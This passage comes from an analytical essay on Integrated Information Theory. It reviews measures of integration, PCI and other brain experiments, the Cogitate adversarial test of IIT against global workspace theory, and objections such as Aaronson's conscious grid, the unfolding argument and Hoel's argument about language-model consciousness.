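Proponents of IIT and functionalists disagree about what can count as a unit. IIT allows units larger than a transistor, but Marshall, Findlay and colleagues require each unit to have integrated causal power of its own, because they argue that a whole with such power can't be built from parts that lack it. Two simulated neurons that affect each other only through a shared processor are unlikely to meet that condition. A functionalist can reject the condition as unmotivated, and integration in a latent state may then matter for consciousness. But it would matter as a fact about functional organisation, and φ_s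 as IIT defines it would still be unknown.

### Where proxies and φ_s agree

A gap of zero is more informative than a high one. Suppose a recording covers every unit, the system visits every state, and the units' next states are independent given the present state. If the gap at some division is exactly zero, neither part influences the other in any state, so φ_s for the whole is also zero. This inference can fail if the system doesn't visit every state. In the second three-unit network, A and B never differ, so the transfer entropy from B to the other two units is zero even though B influences C. A small but nonzero gap does not guarantee a small φ_s, because states that are rare in the recording have full weight in IIT.

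A proxy that tracks one version of the theory perfectly can fail for the next. For copying pairs with evenly spaced reliabilities from 0.5 to 1, the gap and the 2023 φ_s rise together, with a rank correlation of 1. With the cap, the correlation drops to about 0.2, because above a reliability of 0.772 the gap keeps rising while φ_s falls.

Barrett and colleagues also cite *Evaluating approximations and heuristic measures of integrated information* (Sevenius Nilsen, Juel and Marshall, 2019) for proof-of-principle examples in small systems of logic gates. These examples relate an earlier version of Φ to the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. This link can't be extended to realistic models of a whole brain, because Φ has no definite value there to compare with the index.

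Prediction may be more useful for reconstructing a small network's mechanism than as a substitute for φ_s. Away from the jumps, the models that He and colleagues fitted to the results of interventions usually gave a φ_s near the true value. But this approach works only for networks small enough for the exact calculation, so it doesn't overcome the computational limits that led researchers to use proxies.

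## Do brain experiments support integration as a sign of consciousness?

The best evidence comes from people whose consciousness researchers can check independently, such as sleepers who say on waking whether they were dreaming. When these people lose consciousness, disturbing one part of the cortex usually no longer produces a varied response in the rest.

### The perturbational complexity index

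Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI) in 2013, drawing on IIT's idea that a conscious brain must be integrated and capable of many different states. A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse that makes the neurons beneath it fire, and electrodes on the scalp record the response. The researchers average the responses to many pulses. For each place on the cortex and each moment, they write a one if the pulse had a statistically significant effect and a zero if it did not.

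The index is based on the size of this table of ones and zeros after Lempel–Ziv compression, which looks for patterns that have already occurred. Dividing that size by the value for a random table with the same proportion of ones gives a number that usually lies between 0 and 1. If the response stays near the coil, the table is mostly long runs of zeros and compresses well. It also compresses well if activity across the whole cortex rises and falls together, because every row is then the same. A high score therefore requires the response to spread and to differ from place to place.

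The method suits patients who cannot speak or move. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an expert review, explains that the method bypasses the senses and muscles and does not require the patient to take part in a task.

Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set the usual threshold in 2016. They tested 150 people who could describe their experience at the time or afterwards, including 48 with brain injuries. Some were awake, dreaming or under ketamine, while others were in deep sleep or under other anaesthetics and later reported no experience. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error. They chose that threshold using the same people's scores, so the result is weaker evidence than errorless separation in a new group would be.

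New patients provide a fairer test. Patients in a minimally conscious state show slight, inconsistent signs of awareness, such as following a mirror with their eyes. Casarotto's group found scores above the threshold in 36 of 38 of them, and *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) found the same in 11 of 12, which makes 94% overall. But among patients who showed no sign of awareness, 9 of 43 in the first study and 4 of 11 in the second also scored above the threshold. These 13 patients may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the index may have been wrong. No independent test can settle which, so the index's false alarm rate in such patients is unknown.

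Many patients also score close to the threshold. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* (Bai, Xia and colleagues, 2016) gives ranges of 0.19 to 0.31 for unresponsive patients and 0.32 to 0.49 for minimally conscious ones, so a small measurement error could put a patient in the wrong group.

Sleep and most anaesthetics stop people from responding as well as from experiencing anything, so the index might only track responsiveness. In 2015, Simone Sarasso and colleagues gave six volunteers propofol, six xenon and six ketamine until they no longer responded. The index was low under propofol and xenon, and these volunteers reported no experience afterwards. Under ketamine it stayed close to its waking level, and those volunteers described vivid dreams. Six people per drug is a small sample, but the result is hard to explain if the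 index only tracks responsiveness.

Like Φ, PCI involves disturbing the system instead of just watching it, and it is low both when parts are disconnected and when they all do the same thing. But its calculation doesn't partition the system, so it can't identify a weakest point, and it tests the response to a few pulses instead of to every possible state. It also doesn't check whether influence returns to where it started. A pulse could produce a widespread, varied response in a network where signals only run forward, even though the φ_s of the whole network would be zero.

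### Why the response breaks down

*Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* (Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues, 2018) examines the cause of the low scores. In 16 unresponsive patients, the neurons activated by the pulse soon went briefly silent, and the chain of effects broke off. The same silence occurred in 8 healthy sleepers but in none of 20 healthy people who were awake. The wiring in such patients may therefore be partly intact but unable to sustain an exchange of signals.

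This finding fits IIT, because neurons that fall silent after any input can't affect one another for long. But this silence would also disrupt memory, attention and the broadcasting of information across the cortex, which other theories associate with consciousness. Barrett and colleagues therefore regard the PCI results as encouraging for IIT but arguably just as compatible with its main rival, global neuronal workspace theory. According to this theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain amplifies information about it and makes it available to many systems at once.

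### Φ-like measures in brain recordings

A few researchers have applied measures closer to Φ. Angus Leung and colleagues (2021) recorded electrical activity in the brains of 13 fruit flies, awake and under anaesthesia, and estimated the cause–effect structures of IIT 3.0 for a few recording channels at a time. Under anaesthesia, the structures broke up into isolated clusters. The detailed structure distinguished the two states more accurately than Φ alone did. Because the transition probabilities came from recordings, these measures were still proxies for IIT's quantities.

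Andrea Luppi and colleagues (2024) measured Φ_R in brain scans of people under propofol and of patients with disorders of consciousness. Both groups had lower values among a set of regions that normally combine information from the rest of the brain, and the values recovered when the anaesthetic wore off. Luppi and colleagues interpreted these regions as a global workspace, so the result can support a theory that combines ideas from IIT and its rival, global workspace theory.

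Changes in what someone sees provide a different test, because the person stays awake throughout. In *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography*, patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain viewed images with one eye while flashing patterns shown to the other eye could hide those images from awareness. Patterns of integrated information across groups of electrodes matched what the patients saw better than patterns of entropy or mutual information, which are simpler measures of the same signals. The Brighter Side's *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?* summarises an objection by Hakwan Lau and colleagues to experiments of this general kind. Hiding an image usually weakens the brain's processing of it too, so a measure that changes when the image disappears may reflect the strength of processing rather than experience.

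### The test against global workspace theory

Most experiments on consciousness were unlikely to contradict the theory behind them. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a survey in which only 15% of experiments ended up challenging a theory and only 7% tested more than one. The Cogitate Consortium aimed for a stricter test. Proponents of IIT and of global workspace theory agreed in advance on predictions and on what would count as failure, and researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

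Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, recorded brain activity in 256 participants. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging for 120, magnetoencephalography (which records the brain's magnetic fields) for 102, and electrodes inside the skull for 34 epilepsy patients. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each while watching for a few specified targets. Every image was easy to see, so a faint experience could not explain a missing signal.

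| What the two sides predicted | Result for IIT | Result for workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Content is easiest to read from the back of the cortex, and the front adds nothing (IIT); content is also present at the front (workspace) | Held | Held for category, mostly failed for orientation |
| Activity at the back lasts as long as the image (IIT); the front responds briefly at the image's start and end (workspace) | Mostly held, but orientation faded | Held for the start, failed for the end |
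| Visual areas at the back stay synchronised (IIT); the front and back synchronise briefly (workspace) | Failed | Failed on the agreed measure, held on an exploratory one |

A computer could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using the electrodes at the back of the brain, and about 70% using those at the front. Adding the front electrodes to the back ones never improved the results. But the consortium had classed this prediction as non-critical for IIT, because the theory concerns how a system's parts affect one another, not what an observer can read from them. Many other theories also place visual experience at the back of the brain.

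The second prediction was more demanding. IIT met the agreed criteria, but these required lasting activity for only one feature of the image. Activity matched the image's duration at only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, and at only 8 of the 53 there that responded selectively to faces. Information about a face's orientation disappeared after half a second, even though people still saw which way the face was turned. None of the 655 electrodes at the front showed the double response that workspace theory requires.

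The third prediction is the most closely related to integration because it concerns communication between brain areas. IIT's proponents expected early visual areas and areas specialised for faces or objects to stay synchronised at high frequencies for as long as the image was shown. The observed synchrony lasted less than 0.75 seconds, occurred only at low frequencies, and mostly reflected each area's separate response to the image. Ferrante and colleagues call this result the most direct challenge to IIT.

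The theory's proponents replied that only 12 electrodes lay in early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front of the brain, and that the final analysis included electrodes the original plan would have excluded. Both points are reasonable grounds for repeating the test. They also suggested that the relevant synchrony might occur at lower frequencies, but this changes the prediction after the result. *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'* does something similar for the rival theory, emphasising the brief response at the front after an image appears and counting it as confirmation.

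Both theories kept their supporters. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who advised the project, thought such contests could be worthwhile even if neither side gave way, because onlookers might change their minds (Nautilus, *Inside the big bet on consciousness*). *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further round with monkeys and mice, in which denser recordings might settle the argument about missing electrodes.

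However, the project provides little evidence about Φ, because nobody measured Φ or any proxy for it. The predictions depend on a separate conjecture that Φ is highest at the back of the cortex, where neurons form dense, grid-like networks. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could replace such a conjecture without changing the mathematics.

### Weak and strong IIT

In 2022, Mediano and colleagues proposed separating two versions of the theory. According to strong IIT, consciousness in any physical system is identical to the cause–effect structure that the theory describes. Weak IIT is the search for measures of integration and related properties that help explain consciousness in particular settings, such as human sleep and anaesthesia. Someone can accept weak IIT without believing that Φ is the right quantity or that it applies outside brains.

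Almost all the evidence above bears on weak IIT. Barrett and colleagues point out that strong IIT isn't needed to explain the PCI results, though they doubt anyone would have invented the index without IIT. To support strong IIT in particular, an experiment has to test a prediction that follows from the identity and contradicts other theories.

Inactive neurons offer such a test. According to IIT, experience depends on what a system's units could do as well as what they are doing, so an inactive neuron contributes to experience only if it could fire. Preventing inactive neurons from firing should therefore change what an animal perceives, even though no neuron's activity changes. If experience depends on activity alone, perception should stay the same. *Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues,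 2025) describes a plan to try this in mice by using light to control chosen neurons. The difficulty will be making sure that the silenced neurons would have stayed inactive anyway.

The mouse experiment belongs to INTREPID, a second collaboration that tests IIT against two theories based on predictive processing, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. Active inference ties perception to actions, such as eye movements, that reduce uncertainty. Neurorepresentationalism explains perception by the brain's layered model of the causes of its input, and treats action as less essential. Leading proponents of each theory compare the three in a joint review, *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025).

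Two other INTREPID experiments concern the experience of space. Proponents of IIT argue that space feels extended because groups of neighbouring units overlap in a grid. Barrett and colleagues consider this explanation a notable achievement because no other major theory has accounted for such a widespread property of experience. They add that it doesn't depend on being able to measure Φ. If the explanation is right, a gap in the grid should distort perceived space. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, 't Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned test for distortion around the natural blind spot in each eye. *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception* describes a similar test for people with damage to the visual cortex. Consistent distortion in one direction would favour IIT and, to a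 lesser extent, neurorepresentationalism, while no distortion would favour active inference. No results from INTREPID's main experiments seem to have appeared yet.

### The dispute over testability

After the first Cogitate results reached the news in 2023, 124 researchers signed a letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They argued that journalists had presented it as a well-tested theory when the experiments had tested only side assumptions, many of them shared with other theories. In 2025, members of the group, writing as IIT-Concerned, argued in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (*Nature Neuroscience*) that the theory's core claims can't be tested even in principle. They also objected that IIT implies panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists almost everywhere, and might lead people to grant moral rights too widely.

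Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal that IIT makes testable predictions, and that the accusation of pseudoscience reflects a crisis in the rival view that consciousness is a kind of computation. Àlex Gómez-Marín and Anil Seth called for a science "beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness". Barrett and colleagues answer the objection about panpsychism by saying that IIT implies it rather than assumes it, and that every existing account of how matter relates to consciousness seems implausible on inspection.

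The critics are right that Cogitate did not test the core of the theory. Their claim that no experiment could is less convincing, because the prediction about silent neurons comes from the core and could fail. A failure might still not be decisive. Φ has no definite value for a brain, so proponents have to reach their predictions by informal argument, which they can revise afterwards, as they did with the frequency of synchrony. IIT's rivals have the same problem to some degree. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen have questioned whether any of the grand theories has been useful.

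### From human brains to other systems

Researchers can interpret a PCI of 0.31 in a human patient because other people have reported what they experienced at higher and lower values. They have no such reports for a different kind of system, and they can't simply apply the same threshold, because it depends on the strength of the pulse, the number of electrodes and the way human cortex responds. They could disturb a trained network in a similar way and compress its response, but they would have no evidence of which score separates conscious from unconscious systems, or whether any score does.

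The correlation between integration and consciousness may also not hold in artificial systems. In human brains, integration rises and falls with wakefulness, memory and the general ability to process information, so any of these might be what matters. To find out, researchers would have to change integration while keeping the others constant, or find people in whom they vary separately, as experience and responsiveness do under ketamine. In artificial systems, integration can be high for unrelated reasons. For instance, Pae's untrained agents had about twice the Φ_R of the trained ones in the latent state that carries information forward.

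It would help to extend the human correlation to other systems in small steps. An infant or a monkey shares most of the biology behind it, so the inference needs fewer assumptions than it does for a fly, and far fewer than for a computer. For a system that shares none of this biology, a theory has to explain why integration should matter there too. Strong IIT claims that it does, while weak IIT doesn't, but the experiments so far give strong IIT little specific support, and applying it would require measuring the physical machine rather than the network that runs on it.

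Tononi does not use the theory to argue that present-day machines are conscious. With Seth and Ned Block, he argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI running on silicon is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. In *Unconscious by default* (2026), Fleming objects that they define intelligence so broadly that it includes every ability cognitive scientists can measure, which would rule out using any of those abilities as evidence of consciousness.

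## Can integration and experience come apart?

Tononi holds that intelligence is possible without consciousness. IIT also implies the reverse, that a machine could do nothing clever and still be highly conscious. Some critics think this implication refutes the theory. Others argue that whether a system is integrated need not affect what it does, so no behavioural experiment could ever support the theory.

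### An error-correcting circuit

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked only whether IIT picks out the right physical systems, setting aside why experience exists at all. He used a measure close to the Φ of IIT 1.0. For each division of a system into parts A and B, one randomizes A's inputs, holds B's fixed, and calculates the entropy of B's outputs. One then swaps the roles of A and B and adds the two entropies. Φ is the sum for the division where that sum is smallest relative to the size of the smaller part.

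His example is a circuit of n units, each holding a whole number below a large prime p. The circuit treats these numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n points, keeping only the remainders after division by p. Reed–Solomon codes, which let a player read a scratched CD, use the same calculation.

A four-unit example shows why this circuit scores so high. If the units hold a, b, c and d, their new values are a + bx + cx² + dx³ for x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose we separate the first two units from the last two, choose a and b at random, and hold c and d fixed. The last two units become a + 3b and a + 4b, plus constants. Different choices of a and b give different results, so the last two units can take all p² combinations of values, and their entropy is 2 log₂ p bits. The other direction gives the same figure, for a total of 4 log₂ p bits.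 No circuit of this size could lose more at this cut, or at any other division of the units, than this one does.

Isolating one unit loses 2 log₂ p and splitting the circuit in half loses 4 log₂ p, but the two losses are equal relative to the size of the smaller part, so the partitions tie and Φ has no single value. Aaronson broke the tie by making half of the outputs duplicates of the other half. This mixed the information less but made one even split the weakest, which gave the circuit a definite Φ of (n/2) log₂ p. He was uneasy about a measure that needed this change. Still, with 10¹⁴ units, which he thought existing computers could handle, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain.

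A real circuit would do this calculation with many small gates, each wired to only a few others, and that might lower Φ. Aaronson answered that sparse wiring can also mix information thoroughly, as in an expander graph. This is a network in which any fairly small group of units has links to many units outside it, even if each unit has only about three links. One can build such a network from XOR gates, which turn on when an odd number of their inputs are on. Engineers use similar networks in other error-correcting codes. Aaronson accepted that the brain might be an expander but denied that every expander is a brain.

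### The conscious grid

Tononi replied with a 14-page essay, which Aaronson published along with his own answer. According to Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi accepted that a large expander of XOR gates would be conscious and added that it need not be an expander; a flat square grid, with each gate linked only to its neighbours, would be enough.

One of the two layouts is much harder to cut in half than the other. In the expander in this table, a tenth of the gates have a link across the cut.

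| Layout | Links cut with 10,000 gates | Links cut with 1,000,000 gates | Aaronson's estimate of Φ for n gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 1 | Stays small |
| Flat square grid | 100 | 1,000 | Grows as √n |
| Expander | 1,000 | 100,000 | Grows as n |

Barrett and colleagues call the flat grid an "expander grid", but it is not an expander, because the share of its gates with links across the cut shrinks towards zero as the grid grows. The flat grid is harder to reconcile with common sense than Aaronson's original circuit, because it is even simpler.

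Tononi defended the grid partly by describing what it is like to look at a blank wall. The wall seems empty, but you are immediately aware of countless places, each to the left or right of others, above or below them, and near them or far from them. IIT attributes this structure to the overlapping groups of neighbouring units in a grid, so Tononi concluded that a grid, even outside a brain, would experience empty space.

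Aaronson objected that the experience of seeing a wall doesn't show that being a wall feels like anything. He also pointed out that a rope has a rich spatial structure too, including a left-to-right order that a wall lacks. If the structure of what we see is evidence that a grid of gates is conscious, it should also be evidence that a line of gates is, yet he estimated that a line has almost no Φ.

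The larger disagreement is about what can count against a theory of consciousness. Tononi argued that common sense is a poor guide, as it was about whether the Sun goes round the Earth. Aaronson replied that we need some clear cases to establish what we mean by consciousness. If a new thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, we would reject the thermometer, and he considers it just as clear that people are conscious and walls are not. He later noted in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* (2019) that nobody has an independent measure of consciousness against which to calibrate a theory.

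Adam McKenty, a commenter on the exchange, pointed out a weakness in this analogy. We can feel the heat of many things, but each of us can observe only our own consciousness. Someone who had only ever felt heat in an electric kettle might be certain that a frying pan could never be hot, because it has no plug. Our confidence that a grid lacks experience may likewise be a generalization from one case. Aaronson accepted the point but said that his clear cases concern the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. That makes his objection weaker than it first appears, because under IIT intelligence is not a reliable sign of consciousness.

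However, Tononi also relies on clear cases. He cited the cerebellum as evidence for IIT because it has 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion, yet has few links among its modules and seems to contribute little to consciousness. Aaronson asked how anyone knows that the cerebellum lacks an experience of its own. People who lose their cerebellum report that they are still conscious, which shows only that it isn't needed for the consciousness they report. This evidence bears on where human consciousness is located, and a theory deserves some credit for getting that right. But anyone who counts the cerebellum's apparent lack of experience as support for IIT's claim about which systems have any experience at all must also count the grid's apparent lack of experience against it.

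### Do the later formulas change the example?

Aaronson's calculation used a formula that Tononi had already replaced, but IIT 3.0 also assigns a positive Φ to simple circuits. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) gives three connected XOR gates a Φ of 1.875 or 4.125 under that version, depending on their state. Nayebi claimed in 2026 that IIT 4.0 is still open to Aaronson's objection.

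Mayeux's proofs about rings of three-input XOR gates confirm this for the 2023 formulas. Φ is so large in these rings because they have so many relations. Every run of three or more neighbouring gates contributes a distinction, and many of these runs share a gate. In a ring of 20, the bound uses 50 overlapping runs, and any group of them forms a relation, so there are about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, relations. Mayeux proved only that each contributes at least about 0.00000002 ibits, but the total is still tens of millions of ibits.

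The Φ that Aaronson calculated was the loss at the weakest cut, which φ_s now measures. Cutting Mayeux's ring in two places disrupts four gates whether it has 20 gates or a million, so the ring gets no harder to divide as it grows. In IIT 4.0, a system can be fairly easy to divide and still have an astronomical Φ. This weakens Aaronson's complaint about the rope, because a line of gates joined at its ends now counts as richly conscious, but it strengthens his main objection, because the circuit is simpler than any he proposed.

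The cap that Mayner and colleagues added makes φ_s zero in any network without randomness, but very little randomness is enough to reverse this. If each gate in the ring of 20 makes an error once in a thousand steps, the chance that all 20 work correctly is 0.98, so the cap is −log₂ 0.98, or about 0.029 ibits. The loss from every cut is far larger, so the ring's φ_s equals the cap. A smaller set of k gates within the ring has a cap of only k × 0.00144 ibits, so the whole ring again has the highest φ_s. The same reasoning applies to a flat grid of XOR gates with links in both directions, provided the gates make errors rarely enough. Nobody has proved that Φ stays large when the gates are noisy, but the cap limits only φ_s, and such slight noise barely changes the probabilities behind the ring's distinctions.

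Noise does limit how large a circuit can be and still have a high φ_s. In a ring of 10,000 gates with the same error rate, the chance that every gate works correctly is about 0.00005, and φ_s is below 0.001 ibits with or without the cap. A circuit of 10¹⁴ units would therefore need almost perfect gates to have a high φ_s. This helps IIT little, because the same arithmetic applies to any large set of independently noisy units, including neurons.

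### How much experience would a grid have?

In 2026, Barrett and colleagues offered a different defence, arguing that Φ alone should not measure how conscious a system is. A fuller description would include the average of Φ over time, how much the contents of experience vary, and how complex their structure is. A grid whose gates are all off stays that way, so the contents of its experience never change. Its uniform wiring would produce only an experience of empty space, with no sense of time. They conclude that such a grid has a minimal experience, however large its Φ. They accept that this is still counterintuitive, but consider it a much smaller problem than an unlimited quantity of consciousness.

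This defence is an improvement, but it amends the theory, because IIT 4.0 itself equates Φ with the quantity of consciousness. Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, had already asked what that quantity is supposed to be. IIT implies that a grid with ten times your Φ has ten times as much consciousness as you, but it is hard to say what the grid would have ten times as much of. Barrett and colleagues in effect agree that no single amount exists.

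Half of their defence also depends on the gates being inactive. If one gate in a ring of eight starts on, Mayeux's rule leaves three gates on at the next step, then three, then five, and then one again, on the opposite side of the ring. The pattern returns to its starting state after eight steps and then repeats. Mayeux proved that the ring is a conscious system in every state under the 2023 formulas, so the contents of its experience would keep changing (though his bound on Φ covers only the state with every gate on). The rest of the defence is that the ring's structure is simple, which may be enough to make its experience poor. But Barrett and colleagues do not yet have an agreed measure of this complexity, so nobody can calculate how poor the experience would be.

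### Unfolding a network

In the comments, Aaronson also noted that a machine with a small Φ could perfectly simulate a machine with a large one, so the two would behave identically and differ only in Φ. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues developed this point into a more general objection, now known as the unfolding argument.

A loop can be replaced with a row of copies. Suppose a network has two units, A and B, both initially off, and receives the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ in turn. At each step A turns on if B was on or if the current input is on, and B copies A's previous state.

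| Step | A is on if | B is on if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ is on | never |
| 2 | x₂ is on | x₁ is on |
| 3 | x₁ or x₃ is on | x₂ is on |

A and B influence each other, and when both are on, the pair has a positive φ_s under the 2023 formulas. A second network can have three copies of A and three of B, with one pair for each step. Each pair receives the input for its step, and the first pair sends its signals to the second, which sends its signals to the third. The last copy of A is on exactly when x₁ or x₃ is on, as in the original pair, for all eight input sequences. But no signal returns to an earlier copy, so the second network's φ_s is zero.

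*Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) describes the same procedure for networks of any size and concludes that every recurrent network has a feed-forward equivalent over a finite time. Tononi and Christof Koch had already accepted this in *Consciousness* (2014), where they inferred that no behavioural test could settle whether something is conscious. Doerig and colleagues concluded that IIT is either false or outside science. They argued that researchers learn what people experience from what those people say and do. If a feed-forward copy of a person would say and do the same things, IIT predicts a difference in experience that no such evidence could reveal.

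Unfolding usually requires many extra units, but not always. In one two-unit circuit, A takes the opposite of B's last state and B copies A. In another, a unit L flips at every step, and a unit H flips only if L was on. Both circuits run through four states in a fixed cycle, so a lamp that lights in the starting state would flash every fourth step with either one. They would match forever, not just for a limited time. Under the 2023 formulas the first has a φ_s of 2 ibits, while the second has zero as a whole because H never affects L. (The cap gives both zero, since neither is random, but the noisy four-unit networks that He and colleagues built show that randomness does not remove the problem.)

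Hanson and Walker used digital circuits of this kind, with and without feedback, in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020). If only a machine's abstract sequence of states matters, IIT is false, because it treats two versions of the same machine differently. If the wiring matters too, IIT can treat them differently, but no test of the machines' behavior could show IIT to be wrong.

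### From one theory to many

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalised the argument beyond recurrent networks. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026; first released December 2025) explains their framework. To test a theory, researchers compare the experience it predicts from a system's internal workings with the experience they infer from the system's reports and behaviour. Suppose they replace the system with another that behaves identically but works differently. If the prediction changes while the inference does not, at least one of the two predictions must conflict with the inferred experience. If such replacements are always possible, the theory fails before anyone runs an experiment.

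A theory can avoid this by making its predictions depend on behaviour alone, but then it is trivial. According to behaviourism, for example, whatever acts conscious is conscious. No experiment could contradict that, because the prediction only restates the evidence. To escape Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma, a theory's predictions must depend partly, but not entirely, on behaviour.

Hoel argues that theories based on computation face the same dilemma. For any function a computer can calculate, there is a shortest program that calculates it. If a theory makes different predictions for a given program and the shortest one, swapping them produces a conflict. If it makes the same prediction for every equivalent program, its predictions depend only on inputs and outputs. The dilemma would apply to global workspace theory and to higher-order theories, which explain consciousness by a system's representations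 of its own mental states.

Hoel then applies this argument to language models. A deployed model has fixed weights, so a lookup table of answers could in principle replace it. No theory that is both testable and non-trivial could imply that the lookup table is conscious. Hoel argues that language models are much closer to such replacements than brains are, so no acceptable theory could imply that the models are conscious either. The argument doesn't apply to people because they keep learning. Hoel cites a proof by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues that a fixed feed-forward network cannot be a universal replacement for a recurrent network whose connections change, and he proposes that consciousness requires continual learning.

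The proof about learning is useful, but the conclusion about language models does not follow from it. If no testable theory could attribute experience to a system, we would have no scientific way of finding out that it had any, but it could still have some. The argument rules out experience only if we also assume that every fact about consciousness must fall under a testable theory. In addition, the lookup table resembles a language model only in form. With 50,000 possible tokens, a table covering every input of 1,000 tokens would need about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ entries.

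### Replies to the unfolding argument

Proponents of IIT deny that reports and behaviour are the only evidence. In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) agree that both are essential tools but argue that a theory must also account for the character of experience itself. In *Of maps and grids*, the IIT researchers Grasso, Haun and Tononi built their own example of unfolding. They compare a grid-like visual area with a map-like network that has no links between neighbouring units. Both represent a stimulus, direct action towards it and fixate on it equally well, but the researchers argue that only the grid can explain why space feels extended.

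This doesn't remove the difficulty. You may know directly that space feels extended to you, but a scientist testing the theory on other people has only their word for it, and a person with a map-like network could give the same description. In a 2021 reply, Michael Herzog, Aaron Schurger and Doerig argued that first-person experience cannot rescue theories of this type. The appeal to experience can still give someone a reason to prefer IIT to a theory that leaves felt space unexplained, but it can't provide the independent test that critics want.

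A more practical reply comes from *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), which accepts that the feed-forward equivalent always exists but notes that it may be impractically deep. A brain model that updates a thousand times a second would need 60,000 copies of every unit to cover one minute, and another 60,000 to cover a second minute. An experimenter who can switch off individual units can also tell the unfolded network from the original. In the two-unit network above, holding B off throughout makes the third output depend on x₃ alone. In the unfolded version, holding the first copy of B off changes nothing, and only holding the second copy off has that effect.

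Critics can answer that the argument needs only a possible machine, not a practical one, and that the lamp circuits show unfolding can require no extra resources. Probing inside the networks also reveals only how they work, which nobody disputed, and not which of them has experience. But the practical reply does matter for ordinary research, because the people in experiments all have recurrent brains. A link between integration and reported experience among them is evidence about brains like theirs, whatever an unfolded brain would report. The unfolding argument mainly threatens the inference from those brains to systems built differently, which strong IIT needs.

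Two other replies question how the unfolding argument describes a system. *When philosophical nuance matters* points out that IIT already allows consciousness in any material with the right network structure, which is close to functionalism. The unfolding argument rejects IIT only because it defines a system's function coarsely, by inputs and outputs. If the definition also includes how the parts affect one another, the recurrent and unfolded networks have different functions. *Time consciousness* objects to the assumption that a system receives an input at one moment and gives an output at another, with nothing that matters to experience in between. If experience is continuous, matching inputs to outputs at separate moments may leave out part of what a theory has to explain.

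The breadth of the argument is also a reason to be suspicious of it. Hoel's own extension shows that a standard ruling out IIT also rules out most of its rivals, including theories that appeal to no special causal structure. We could accept that consciousness science has almost no testable theories, but it seems better to conclude that the standard is too strict. Researchers normally judge a theory by how well it explains many kinds of evidence together, not by whether someone could imagine a machine that separates one kind from the rest. But if support for IIT depends on its overall plausibility, its proponents can't dismiss Aaronson's grid by saying that intuitions about plausibility don't matter.

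### Doubts about the axioms and exclusion

Proponents accept the conscious grid because they trust the axioms more than common sense, so their position depends largely on whether the axioms deserve that trust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are called axioms because they are supposed to be obviously true. The philosopher Tim Bayne argued in 2018 that some are not obvious and that others are obvious but have too little content to constrain a theory. For example, it seems undeniable that an experience is specific if this only means that each experience is the one it is, but it doesn't follow that a conscious system must single out one state by the formula in IIT 4.0.

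Not everyone shares his doubts. *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* counts the axioms among the theory's strengths and finds that they cover every property of experience its author can think of. Someone could accept the axioms and still reject the step from them to integrated information. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, argues that Tononi never justified the principle linking experience to integrated information, and that a deliberately trivial theory could explain the same evidence equally well. Aaronson similarly found no derivation of Φ from the postulates, and took the repeated changes to its formula as a sign that the postulates don't determine one.

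The exclusion axiom makes a system's experience depend on its surroundings. In the toy system of Albantakis and colleagues, strengthening C's links with the conscious pair AB until the trio had the higher score would end the pair's own experience, even if the links between A and B stayed the same. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2019 objection by the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch on this point. Such dependence is hard to reconcile with the axiom that experience exists for itself. Even more oddly, under the rule that Marshall and colleagues use for exact ties, two overlapping systems can both fail to be conscious even though each would be conscious without the other.

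Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* applies the rule to people: if the members of a group communicated so intensely that the group had more integrated information than any one of them, the group would become conscious and its members would no longer be conscious. Proponents can reply that this won't happen in practice, because conversation connects two people far more weakly than either brain is connected internally. But direct links between brains could in principle become strong enough. When the group's φ_s rose above that of its members, they would all lose their own experience at once, though nothing they said or did would have to change at that moment.
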